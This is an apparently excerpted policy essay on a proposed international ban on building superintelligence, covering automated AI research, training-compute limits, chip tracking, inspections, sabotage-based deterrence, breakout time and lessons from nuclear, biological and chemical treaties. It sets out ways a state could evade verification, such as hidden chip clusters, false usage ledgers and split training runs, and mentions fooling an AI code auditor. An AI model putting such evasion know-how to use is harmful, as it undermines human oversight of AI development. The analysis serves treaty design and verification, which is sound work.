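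Evidence from 2026 suggests this judgement is out of date for the leading companies. Anthropic reported in September that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make those ratings. OpenAI said the same month, in *Research acceleration*, that it had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. According to Help Net Security, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the intern completed successfully needed human intervention.

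The results of an independent test were less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. The sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill say in a press release republished by Orlando Advocate that AI can "automate research to build smarter AI". That claim is too strong if they mean that AI can do so alone.

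On this evidence, AI cannot yet replace AI researchers, but it can already make them faster. The main shortage in a small illegal group would be skilled people, and a model that did most of the programming would partly make up for it. A ban that began now should therefore cover the use of leading models for forbidden research.

Such a rule might be workable for models that companies run themselves. Scher and colleagues note that many companies already watch for users who want help making biological weapons, though it is unclear how thorough this monitoring is. Requests for help with AI research would be harder to recognise because they can look like ordinary programming, so a company that checked for them would have to read a lot of innocent customers' work.

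Nobody could reliably apply the rule to open-weight models, because users can run them privately. Scher and colleagues accept that preventing this is not feasible. The cluster limit would not help much. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte per weight. Someone could legally run a model that large on unmonitored chips and ask it to do forbidden research.

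How dangerous this is depends on how capable open-weight models are. When Xiaomi's leading model appeared in September, VentureBeat described it as the best open-weight model, but it scored well below Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis's index. Open-weight models are therefore probably less useful for AI research than the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use internally. This gap offers only temporary protection, because developers may release much stronger open-weight models while governments negotiate. Banning publication of the most capable models' weights early would preserve more of the gap, and governments could do this before agreeing on anything else.

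The Sanders–Casar bill deals with automated research more directly. Casar said it would immediately halt AI that can "develop new AI instead of humans". This could prevent companies from building the systems that most worry Scher and colleagues, depending on the bill's wording. A ban on any model that helps to write AI software would forbid most leading models, while a ban on only those that need no human help might apply too late.

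### What people could still use, and what industry would lose

Under the MIRI draft, people could keep using the chatbots and programming assistants that existed when the agreement began. Companies could update these models within the limit on further training. By a common rule of thumb, 10^23 operations is enough to train a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time on about 170 billion more tokens, or pieces of words. That should be plenty to update the model on recent events, but far too little to retrain it from scratch.

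Many specialised systems would be unaffected. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much computing power to train as GPT-4, which would put it well below the level where the MIRI draft requires approval. He thinks doctors, scientists and engineers with good tools could achieve almost everything people want from AGI, though cures for diseases would take longer. He also quotes Michael Webb, an economist formerly at DeepMind, who thought models of GPT-4's generation could support 20 or 30 years of economic growth if companies kept improving how people used them. That is one person's guess, but businesses usually take years to make full use of a new technology, so existing models probably still have much unrealised value.

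AI companies would lose the chance to sell better general models. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of full speed, the largest new training run allowed by the MIRI draft would cost about $1.4 million, compared with about $700 million for a run of 5 × 10^26 operations. The business of training ever larger models would essentially disappear, and many of the people who do it would lose their jobs. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff.

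The companies would also save what they now spend on training and could keep charging for existing models, so some might become more profitable for a while. Their investors would probably still lose heavily, because they have paid for expected growth as well as current sales. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

The draft agreement would let chip companies keep making existing designs, but it would forbid work on better AI chips, restrict sales to countries outside the agreement and allow governments to limit yearly production. People would still need chips to run AI, but a company such as Nvidia, which earns money by replacing each generation of chips with a faster one, would lose much of its reason to invest. Customers would also be worse off, because the cost of running AI would fall more slowly.

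Aguirre's plan would restrict the industry less at first. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would fit under his limit, so companies could continue if they met the licensing rules. He expects them to put more effort into smaller, specialised products, and argues that start-ups should welcome this because AGI would otherwise eventually take over their markets. This argument is less likely to persuade the few companies that expect to own AGI.

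The benefits lost to the MIRI limits would also grow over time. In the first year, people would miss only the models that companies were about to release, but after 20 years they would miss two decades of improvements. Most people would never know which of those improvements would have been safe.

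## Could violations be detected and stopped?

A government has little reason to respect limits on AI if its rivals can secretly ignore them, so it needs verification, meaning ways to check that they are complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews the options, assuming that a cheating government might spend billions of dollars on deceiving inspectors. It concludes that governments could probably verify many agreements on AI even if they had to start very soon, but that most of the technical methods need years of development first. Until then, inspectors could make up for missing technology by getting more access to data centres, so a ban that began now would be unusually intrusive. Like the draft agreement, the review comes from researchers at MIRI, which wants a halt, so there is more reason to trust the weaknesses it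 admits than its optimism about verification.

### Finding the chips that already exist

The largest data centres are easy to find. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so 100,000 of them need as much electricity as a city. Satellites can detect the substations and waste heat, and companies often announce such sites. For smaller clusters, officials would rely on owners' declarations, sales records, interviews with technicians and payments to people who handed in their chips.

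Scher and colleagues propose a timetable that starts with the biggest clusters. The table compares this timetable with how quickly each cluster could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations for new training.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach the limit | Deadline for monitoring | How easy it is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Probably easy |
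| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Becoming difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Difficult |

For all but the largest clusters, the deadline falls at about the time a cluster could first reach the limit. Intelligence services would therefore have to find the largest sites before the agreement began. The draft's 120-day deadline for all clusters of more than 16 chips is stricter than this timetable, and two years seems more realistic.

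Most chips are in a few large facilities, so officials could account for the majority quickly. But the danger depends on how many chips they miss. If a country had a million H100s and officials found 99% of them, the remaining 10,000 could together reach the limit in little more than a day. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and that wide range shows how incomplete the records are.

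Governments could begin looking for violations with methods they already have. Foreign inspectors would have to enter private data centres and see who had bought chips, which many companies would resent. If officials moved the chips to a monitored site, owners could still keep them and use them remotely.

### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run the process behind most AI chips. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants for all leading AI chips, which is few enough for inspectors to watch.

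Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. They could do this with today's technology if TSMC and its customers let them in. Chinese factories would have to admit inspectors too, because China is building its own supply chain. Tracking will become harder as more countries learn to make advanced chips.

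Chips that reported their own location would reduce the need for inspectors. A chip would answer messages from servers around the world. Because nothing travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This would be less intrusive than an inspection, since it could reveal only a chip's general location. The chip would prove its identity by signing each reply with a secret digital key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough against a determined state.

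In late 2024, they expected secure new chips to take at least two years. They thought a separate secure processor, sealed into a tamper-proof case with an existing chip, might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and fit. Earlier that year, Onni Aarne and colleagues had estimated that secure on-chip controls would take two to five years. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and still expected two to five years. Governments that want this technology ready for a ban would have to start funding it well before they agree to the ban.

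### Checking what declared chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check that nobody is using them for forbidden training. The crudest method is to switch the chips off and make sure they stay off. The MIRI draft would require this wherever no better method worked.

Slow cables are a less costly option. They can carry enough data to run models but not to train large ones, and Scher and Thiergart think data centres could install them with minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. They would need access to the building but not to the company's code. The method would become less effective if researchers learned to train models with much less communication between chips.

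A data centre could also keep a ledger of everything its chips did. Inspectors would repeat part of the work on computers that both sides trusted, then check that the unexplained chip time was too short for a forbidden training run. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 280,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, so inspectors would need to account for more than 96% of them to rule out such a run, or 99.7% over a year.

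Random checks make this easier. If 4% of a month's entries were false, repeating 100 randomly chosen pieces of work would have a 98% chance of exposing at least one, assuming a repeat always reveals a false entry. It may be harder to build a data centre that both the United States and China would trust with their companies' secrets.

Secure processors attached to the chips could eventually compare the chips' memory with their owners' declarations, without showing the contents to inspectors. Scher and Thiergart think one version would take less than two years to design and test. Measuring a data centre's power use would be even less intrusive, but they doubt that it could reliably show what a determined state was doing.

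The MIRI draft would allow lighter checks at sensitive sites, such as military data centres. Governments would find this easier to accept, but inspectors would learn less about the sites where a rival would most expect to find a secret project.

### Looking for undeclared sites

These checks cover only chips that inspectors know about. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for hidden data centres, because AI chips are hard to tell from other computers at a distance. They think a search might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find smaller sites, with about 10,000 chips. On either estimate, a search could miss a site large enough to break the training limit within days or weeks.

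Under the MIRI draft, a country that suspected a hidden site could request a "challenge inspection". The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But every inspection would need the unanimous approval of the executive council, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. This is a serious flaw, because these two countries are the best able to run a secret project. Letting each demand inspections of the other would fix it, though both might be less willing to sign such a treaty.

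Both countries would also continue their own spying, and the draft would forbid them to interfere with each other's satellites. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet. If they were right, an early agreement would be much easier to verify than a late one.

### Checking a ban on research

AI research is harder to monitor than training because a few people with a few computers can sometimes do it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind two leading models took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to build better frontier models eventually need more chips, which makes them easier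 to detect.

Scher lists 28 ways to check or support a research ban. Eight deal with secret projects, 12 with organisations that have declared themselves, five with the use of declared chips, and three with keeping dangerous models and knowledge from spreading.

He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to work best against secret projects, and governments could use both immediately. A secret project needs staff, and some of them may fear superintelligence. Governments could pay them to come forward and give their families asylum. An American programme gives people who report financial misconduct 10–30% of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

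Inspectors could also interview researchers, perhaps with an official from the researcher's own country present to prevent abuse. They could search offices under a warrant from an international judge. Scher also includes lie detectors, although scientists have not established that they are reliable.

Auditors could work on site full time at companies that once built frontier models. AI could read the companies' code and alert a person only when it found signs of forbidden research. This would protect trade secrets better than human review, but inspectors would need to know that the AI had seen all the code and that nobody could fool it.

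Scher keeps the MIRI draft's estimate that governments would need to watch thousands or tens of thousands of people, but the number could be much larger if they also watched people on the edges of the field. According to Scher and colleagues, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and around a million work for the most relevant hardware companies. A large intelligence service could probably monitor tens of thousands of people, but most of them would be innocent. Scher acknowledges that officials could also use the same powers against political opponents.

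He guesses that criminal penalties would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. Even 1% could matter. If 20,000 people did such research before the ban, 1% would be equivalent to 200 people working full time, and the DeepSeek-V3 paper lists only 199 authors. But if they were scattered and could not publish, they would probably achieve less than a single company's staff.

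AI could soon make these headcounts much less useful. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project might then need only chips and a capable model. However, governments could monitor AI systems closely with fewer legal and moral objections than if they monitored people. Scher also suggests preventing the development of new models that are good at AI research, for instance by limiting code to 5% of their training data and testing the resulting models. Limiting code would also make the models worse at ordinary programming, and nobody can yet prove that a model lacks an ability.

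Scher is still unsure how easily governments could verify a research ban, and he considers secret data centres the biggest difficulty. In a 2025 talk, he called this a weak point of the MIRI plan. He and his colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large project with many researchers and chips, but they are less confident that it would notice a few people developing a new kind of AI on ordinary computers.

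### From complaints to the use of force

Under the MIRI draft, a country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the executive council found a violation, it could impose extra monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. Members could ban visas and chip exports, freeze assets and appeal to the UN Security Council.

If these measures failed, any member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The draft permits force only as a last resort, except in emergencies. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not annex territory or try to overthrow the target country's government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack afterwards.

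States have sometimes attacked other countries' nuclear programmes. The United States and Israel reportedly used a computer program called Stuxnet to destroy Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. But a treaty cannot take away the rights of a country that has not signed it, and many governments would reject the draft treaty's claim that self-defence can justify attacking an AI project before it has harmed anyone. A promise that the attack had limited aims might not reassure the target country, especially if that country had nuclear weapons.

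Enforcement would be hardest against the United States or China. Council decisions need consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself. The main restraint on each would be fear of what the other might do alone.

### Deterrence by sabotage

That fear is the basis of the strategy proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta. The strategy is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". A state that saw a rival trying to dominate others through AI would sabotage the rival's project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. If every state expected this, none would have much reason to seek dominance through AI.

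Threatening to sabotage a rival's project is attractive mainly because it needs neither trust nor a treaty. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to punish an attack that everyone would notice. Sabotage, however, has to happen before the rival succeeds, so a state must detect the project, judge how close it is and be able to stop it. A state can't know when to strike if nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous. Destroying a data centre might also achieve little if the model survived elsewhere. Fear of sabotage also gives each side a reason to hide its projects, which makes them harder to judge.

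A mistaken attack on a suspected AGI project could start a war. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a rival is running a secret project. Suppose also that intelligence services detect 80% of real projects, but raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. About three-quarters of alarms would then be false. If a government attacked after every alarm, and each mistaken attack had a 10% chance of causing a nuclear war, false alarms would create about a 14% risk of nuclear war over 30 years.

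These numbers are only illustrative, but they show the value of inspections. If inspectors checked each alarm independently and made errors at the same rates, 84% of the alarms they confirmed would be real, and the risk of war from mistaken attacks would fall below 1% over the 30 years. Threats of sabotage therefore seem much safer as a supplement to a ban than as a replacement. Governments can also tell more easily whether someone has broken a ban's rules, such as a limit on training, than whether someone is attempting "dominance".

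### Breakout time

The time other countries have to react depends on the breakout time, which is how long a violator would need to build the forbidden system. The MIRI draft keeps chips in working order, so a government could expel the inspectors and start training at once. With 100,000 H100s, it could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, the size assumed earlier for today's best models, in about 58 days. If superintelligence took 100 times as much computing power, the same chips would need 16 years. Nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence would take, so the breakout time could range from weeks to decades. Two months might be enough for a cyberattack or an air strike, but probably not for sanctions to work.

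If governments dismantled the chips and the supply chain instead, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Other countries would then have time to notice the new factories and try diplomacy, and less reason to attack on weak evidence. But people would lose most of the AI services they now use. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to work, so they do not think the extra time is clearly worth losing those services. This is reasonable if monitoring does work, but dismantling would protect people much better if it doesn't.

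A compromise would be to make chips that need regular approval from several governments to keep running. If a country left the agreement, the others could withhold their approval and its chips would stop working. This would require the same kind of secure hardware, which is still years away. For now, the draft relies on a rule that a country must give 12 months' notice before leaving and hand over or disable its large clusters. A country leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to obey.

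### The yearly chance that a secret project succeeds

Scher and colleagues say it is hard to predict how well their measures would work, and they give no yearly probability of a secret project succeeding. A simple model shows what an estimate would need. Let *s* be the chance that someone starts a secret project in a given year, *d* the chance that others find and stop it in each year it runs, *T* the number of years it needs, and *w* the chance that it would work if left alone. The chance that a successful project starts in a given year is then

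*s* × (1 − *d*)^*T* × *w*

The table assumes that *s* is 5% and *w* is 50%. Both values are invented.

| Years the project needs | If others stop half of projects each year | If others stop a fifth each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 0.3% |

The ban in the earlier 30-year example stops helping if the yearly chance of a breach exceeds about 1.4%. On these numbers, weak detection would be good enough if a secret project took ten years, but not if it took one. Dismantling chips could make such a project take longer, and so could do as much as better inspections to prevent it from succeeding.

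Nobody can estimate the real values confidently. The chance that someone starts a project depends on decisions that governments would keep secret, and the time it needs depends on how hard superintelligence is to build. The detection rate is hard to learn from experience because undiscovered projects are never recorded. Governments could measure part of it in trials before a ban began. One country would hide a small cluster of chips, with its rival's agreement, and the rival's inspectors would try to find it. Governments would learn much less from such trials about the inspectors' chances of finding a few researchers with a new idea.

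## What have earlier bans on dangerous technologies achieved?

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to restrain weapons, from ancient laws against poisoned arrows to modern treaties. They found that states usually compete without any such agreement. The agreements that last tend to cover weapons that seem horrible but are not especially useful. It also helps if the rule is simple, states can see whether others obey it, and only a few states have to agree.

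Scharre and Lamberth call an agreement successful if it restrains states, even if some cheat. That standard is sensible for most weapons, but a ban on AGI might have to meet a much higher one.

### Nuclear weapons

Nobody seriously tried to ban the atomic bomb before the United States tested the first one in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan the next month. The physicist Leo Szilard had urged colleagues to keep their research on nuclear fission secret, mainly from Nazi Germany. Katja Grace concludes that he had limited or ambiguous success at best, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

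In June 1946, the American representative Bernard Baruch told a new UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Under the Baruch Plan, an international body would control the raw materials for bombs and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union, which was already working on its own bomb, wanted the American bombs destroyed first. According to the LessWrong post *you need to know about the baruch plan*, the two sides haggled until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

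Boudreaux and colleagues conclude, in a study Hatz cites, that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They expect rivals to reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. China could raise the same objection to the MIRI draft.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, had a more modest aim. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and forbade every other member to acquire them. In return, members could have nuclear power, and the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that members do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Finke notes that no international body had held so much control through a voluntary agreement before.

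According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The Cuban missile crisis had also frightened them. According to Finke, John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the crisis would end in nuclear war at one in three or higher.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has done very well compared with what people expected at the time. Scharre and Lamberth report that many people expected 25 to 30 countries to have nuclear weapons within a few decades, but only nine have them today. Three of the nine, India, Pakistan and Israel, never joined the treaty. Iraq did join, but it ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors did not uncover until after the 1991 Gulf War, because they had mostly visited the sites Iraq declared. North Korea announced its withdrawal in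 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. It still has nuclear weapons, although according to Finke the UN does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

A record as good as the NPT's might not be good enough for AGI. In the 56 years since the NPT took effect, four countries (India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea) have built their first nuclear bomb, which works out to about a 7% chance each year. If people breached an AGI ban at the same rate, the chance of at least one breach in 30 years would be about 89%. The ban in the earlier example stops helping once the chance of a breach exceeds 43%, or 34% if background risk is included.

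North Korea is the only one of the four that had joined the treaty before it built a bomb. Counting only North Korea gives a rate of 1.8% a year, or about 42% over 30 years, which is close to the limit. The comparison is rough because countries that wanted a bomb after 1945 knew that one would work, while nobody yet knows how to build a superintelligence.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. Several countries had done so for decades, but they gave up fairly little by joining. The United States had already ended its offensive programme in 1969, and natezsharpe points out that there was no direct economic incentive to keep germ weapons and that armies had more effective weapons. Vaccine research and defensive work remained legal.

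The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. An organisation called Biopreparat hid much of the work inside what looked like a civilian drug industry. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a violation but did not understand its scale until a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, but nobody was punished. Other countries later negotiated a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001.

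The Soviet programme is the most worrying precedent for a ban on AGI, because a superpower that had helped negotiate the treaty broke it on a huge scale for well over a decade. The case is some evidence against Scher and colleagues' hope that intelligence services would notice a large secret AI project, though an AI ban would have inspectors and a large data centre is easier to find than a germ laboratory. Pasechnik's disclosures also support Aaron Scher's emphasis on whistleblowers, although they came 14 years after the convention took effect.

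The Soviet case also weakens the argument that states will avoid superintelligence because it could kill whoever owns it. Soviet leaders built biological weapons even though the germs could infect their own side.

### Chemical weapons

Countries tried several times to ban poison gas. In 1899 they agreed not to use projectiles that spread it. Scharre and Lamberth explain that during the First World War, Germany used a loophole in this agreement by releasing gas from canisters. A company that split one forbidden training run into several legal ones would be using a similar loophole.

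A 1925 agreement banned the use of gas in war but let countries keep stocks of it, and several major powers said they would no longer be bound if an enemy broke the agreement. In the Second World War, Germany used gas to murder people who could not retaliate, but did not use it against powers that could. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that fear of retaliation restrains states much more than the law does.

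The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them. Countries gave up a useful weapon, because even the threat of gas forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which slows them down and makes them shoot less accurately. Inspectors visit declared weapons sites and ordinary chemical plants, so the civilian industry has been able to continue. By 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile.

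Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over the weapons it declared. International investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine after it joined. The United States fired missiles at Syrian military sites in 2017 and 2018, but Bashar al-Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in 2024.

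The Chemical Weapons Convention seems to be the best model for inspecting an industry that makes both useful and dangerous things. But its inspectors could confirm only that Syria had destroyed the weapons it declared. The weapons Syria kept or made afterwards killed many people but didn't threaten humanity, so the convention could survive the violation, whereas humanity might not survive a similar failure with superintelligence.

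### Genetic engineering and human cloning

Biologists first combined DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s. In July 1974, a group of leading American researchers asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments, such as adding genes from cancer-causing viruses to bacteria. The moratorium was voluntary, and scientists checked on each other informally. It halted some kinds of research for only about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it in February 1975 with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments.

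Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium, but researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules that followed. In 1977, while racing to clone the insulin gene, they used genetic material that the government had not yet approved. They said they had destroyed the results and started again. Drugs made with the new methods reached patients in the 1980s.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the Asilomar safety rules allowed decades of research without a documented public health incident. That record is encouraging, but the experiments may never have been very dangerous. Asilomar is also a precedent for a pause rather than a ban. The scientists wanted to continue their research, had a good idea of how to contain the bacteria, and could agree on rules at one meeting.

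Human cloning is a closer match for AGI in one respect, because governments acted before anyone had done it. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, dozens of countries banned cloning to produce a baby. The UN adopted a declaration against human cloning in 2005, but it is not binding, and the United States has no federal ban. Nobody has yet produced credible evidence of a cloned child.

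Banning human cloning meant giving up little. Cloning might have helped some infertile people, but Dolly the sheep was the only success from 277 reconstructed eggs, so early attempts on humans would probably have caused many miscarriages and deaths. The blogger natezsharpe adds that most people found the idea repugnant, and that anyone who tried it would have to wait years for results while the children grew up.

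Rules against heritable gene editing, which alters an embryo in ways its descendants can inherit, did not stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui. In November 2018, he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Many countries and China's own guidelines prohibited the practice, but the guidelines carried little threat of punishment. There were no routine inspections, and the project became public only after the girls were born. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and China later made the practice a crime.

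This outcome was tolerable for gene editing. The violation was terrible for medical ethics, but it affected three children, including one born later, and governments could respond by strengthening the rules. It also shows that a small team can do what nearly every expert in its field has condemned. If a similar team could build a superintelligence, punishing the team's leader afterwards might be impossible.

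### How AGI compares

The table compares the cases on five features that affect whether a ban can work. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Technology | Military value | Commercial value | Visibility | Agreement on the danger | Would one violation defeat the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Low, though nuclear power is valuable | Fairly high | High | No |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Low, though related research is valuable | Low | High | Usually not, but a severe pandemic might |
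| Chemical weapons | Moderate | Low, though the wider industry is huge | Medium | High | No |
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Uncertain | Small then, large later | Low | Mixed | Probably not |
| Human cloning and heritable gene editing | Low | Low to moderate | Low before a birth | High | No |
| AGI | Very high if people can control it | Very high | High for large training runs, low for research | Low | Possibly |

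AGI has the military appeal of nuclear weapons, and much of the research would be as hard to detect as work on biological weapons. AGI also has far more commercial value than any of the banned products. Countries could give up chemical weapons and keep their chemical industries, but AI companies expect to sell AGI itself. If a ban allowed narrower AI tools, these companies would lose less, but they would still give up more than the chemical industry did.

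Weak agreement on the danger may be easier to change than the other features. BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* points out that diplomats tried to control atomic bombs only after the world had seen them destroy two cities. A dangerous AI might give no such demonstration until it was too late. The compilation also notes that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, while nobody can see a point at which better AI would stop being useful. A country could therefore feel safe under a limit on warheads but might always want better AI than a limit allowed.

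The last column matters most because if an illegal AGI could lead to an uncontrollable superintelligence within weeks, the ban would have to work every time. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* contrasts this kind of danger with nuclear power. Two reactors are about twice as risky as one, so rules that prevent most reactors prevent most of the risk. Rules that prevented most dangerous AI systems would be inadequate if a single system could endanger everyone.

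### What supporters of a ban take from history

Supporters mostly use these cases to show that the development of a technology is not inevitable. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects dozens of projects that people delayed or abandoned. States undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, planned a weapon 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Maas finds that governments sometimes stopped because of cost or infighting, but in a few cases they seem to have cared about the danger, their treaties or public opinion.

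Supporters also have examples of people refusing very valuable technologies. AI Impacts estimates that cooling the planet by putting particles into the upper atmosphere could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much, but climate scientists and campaigners have prevented most research into it. Many countries have restricted nuclear power, sometimes at a cost of tens of billions of dollars a year.

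The climate example shows that people can resist a large benefit. But AI Impacts doubts how strong the temptation was, because no company or government could have kept most of the value. A cooler planet benefits everyone, whereas the owner of an AGI could sell access to it. The example also shows that a scientific taboo can be fragile. After the editor of a leading journal broke this one, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

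### What sceptics take from it

Many countries could have built nuclear weapons and did not, so some sceptics' view that a valuable technology always arrives seems wrong. Luke Drago, who also rejects this view, quotes the start-up Mechanize as claiming that AI agents able to replace human workers completely "will inevitably be created". Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind, similarly presents advanced AI as part of an unstoppable wave, and *Efficacy of AI Activism* takes this to imply that protests for a moratorium will fail.

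A narrower but much stronger objection is that no ban has held for long against anything with comparable military and commercial value. Péczeli (2024), an arms control specialist, thinks arms control can manage competition in emerging technologies but not limit their development. Scher, who supports a ban, concedes part of the point. The treaty that phased out ozone-destroying gases is often cited as a success against commercial interests, but the market for those gases was worth around $10 billion, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion in 2025. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it.

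Arms control has also mostly limited how many countries had a weapon, or how many weapons they had. A ban on AGI would have to prevent the first one from being built. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difference and cite the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons as a case where governments acted early. Militaries could have built such lasers but have not fielded them. However, they gave up little, because the ban still lets them use lasers that temporarily dazzle an enemy.

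Acting early also helps because, as Scharre and Lamberth point out, armies find it easier to give up a weapon they do not yet depend on. But early rules often fail because nobody can predict how a technology will develop. Rules based on a weapon's purpose have done better than rules based on technical details, which is a problem for a limit on training compute. A rule based on a purpose such as "building superintelligence" would stay relevant for longer, but the purpose would be harder to prove, so the MIRI draft's presumption about unauthorised large training runs seems a sensible compromise.

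On balance, the history of earlier bans suggests that a long delay is more achievable than a permanent ban. Scharre and Lamberth say that nonproliferation agreements can at best slow the spread of weapons. A similar delay to AGI could be enough if alignment researchers needed only 30 years, but not if the ban had to last forever.

### Which cases people choose

Selective examples can support either reading of the record. Supporters of a ban tend to list bans that held, many of them on things that few people wanted. The blogger natezsharpe admits that several of his examples date from about 1963 to 1975, when the superpowers may have been unusually willing to cooperate.

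Maas worries about the opposite bias. People remember weapons that appeared despite efforts to stop them and forget those that nobody built. When they remember an abandoned project, they tend to assume it could never have worked. He is right about this, but he may overcorrect for it in his own list. He includes the early electric car, which lost to petrol cars partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but surely also because its batteries were poor. A technology's failure in the market is not evidence that a government could have banned it.

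Scharre and Lamberth avoid some of this bias by including failures, but their list covers only attempts at restraint, so it leaves out weapons that nobody tried to limit and projects that governments dropped quietly. AI Impacts has begun a broader collection in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, but it has investigated just three cases in detail. It lists banned weapons and human genetic engineering only as plausible cases.

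A fairer test would be to list every technology that experts at some past date, such as 1950, considered feasible and valuable, then check which ones people tried to stop and which of those somebody built anyway. None of these works does that, so they don't establish how often bans succeed.

Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where it fails, because we can learn from it which nuclear policies would not work for AI. Used this way, earlier bans are better for finding flaws in a draft treaty than for predicting whether it would last. For example, Iraq and the Soviet Union hid weapons programmes from other treaty members, which is another reason to remove the American and Chinese vetoes over inspections from the MIRI draft.
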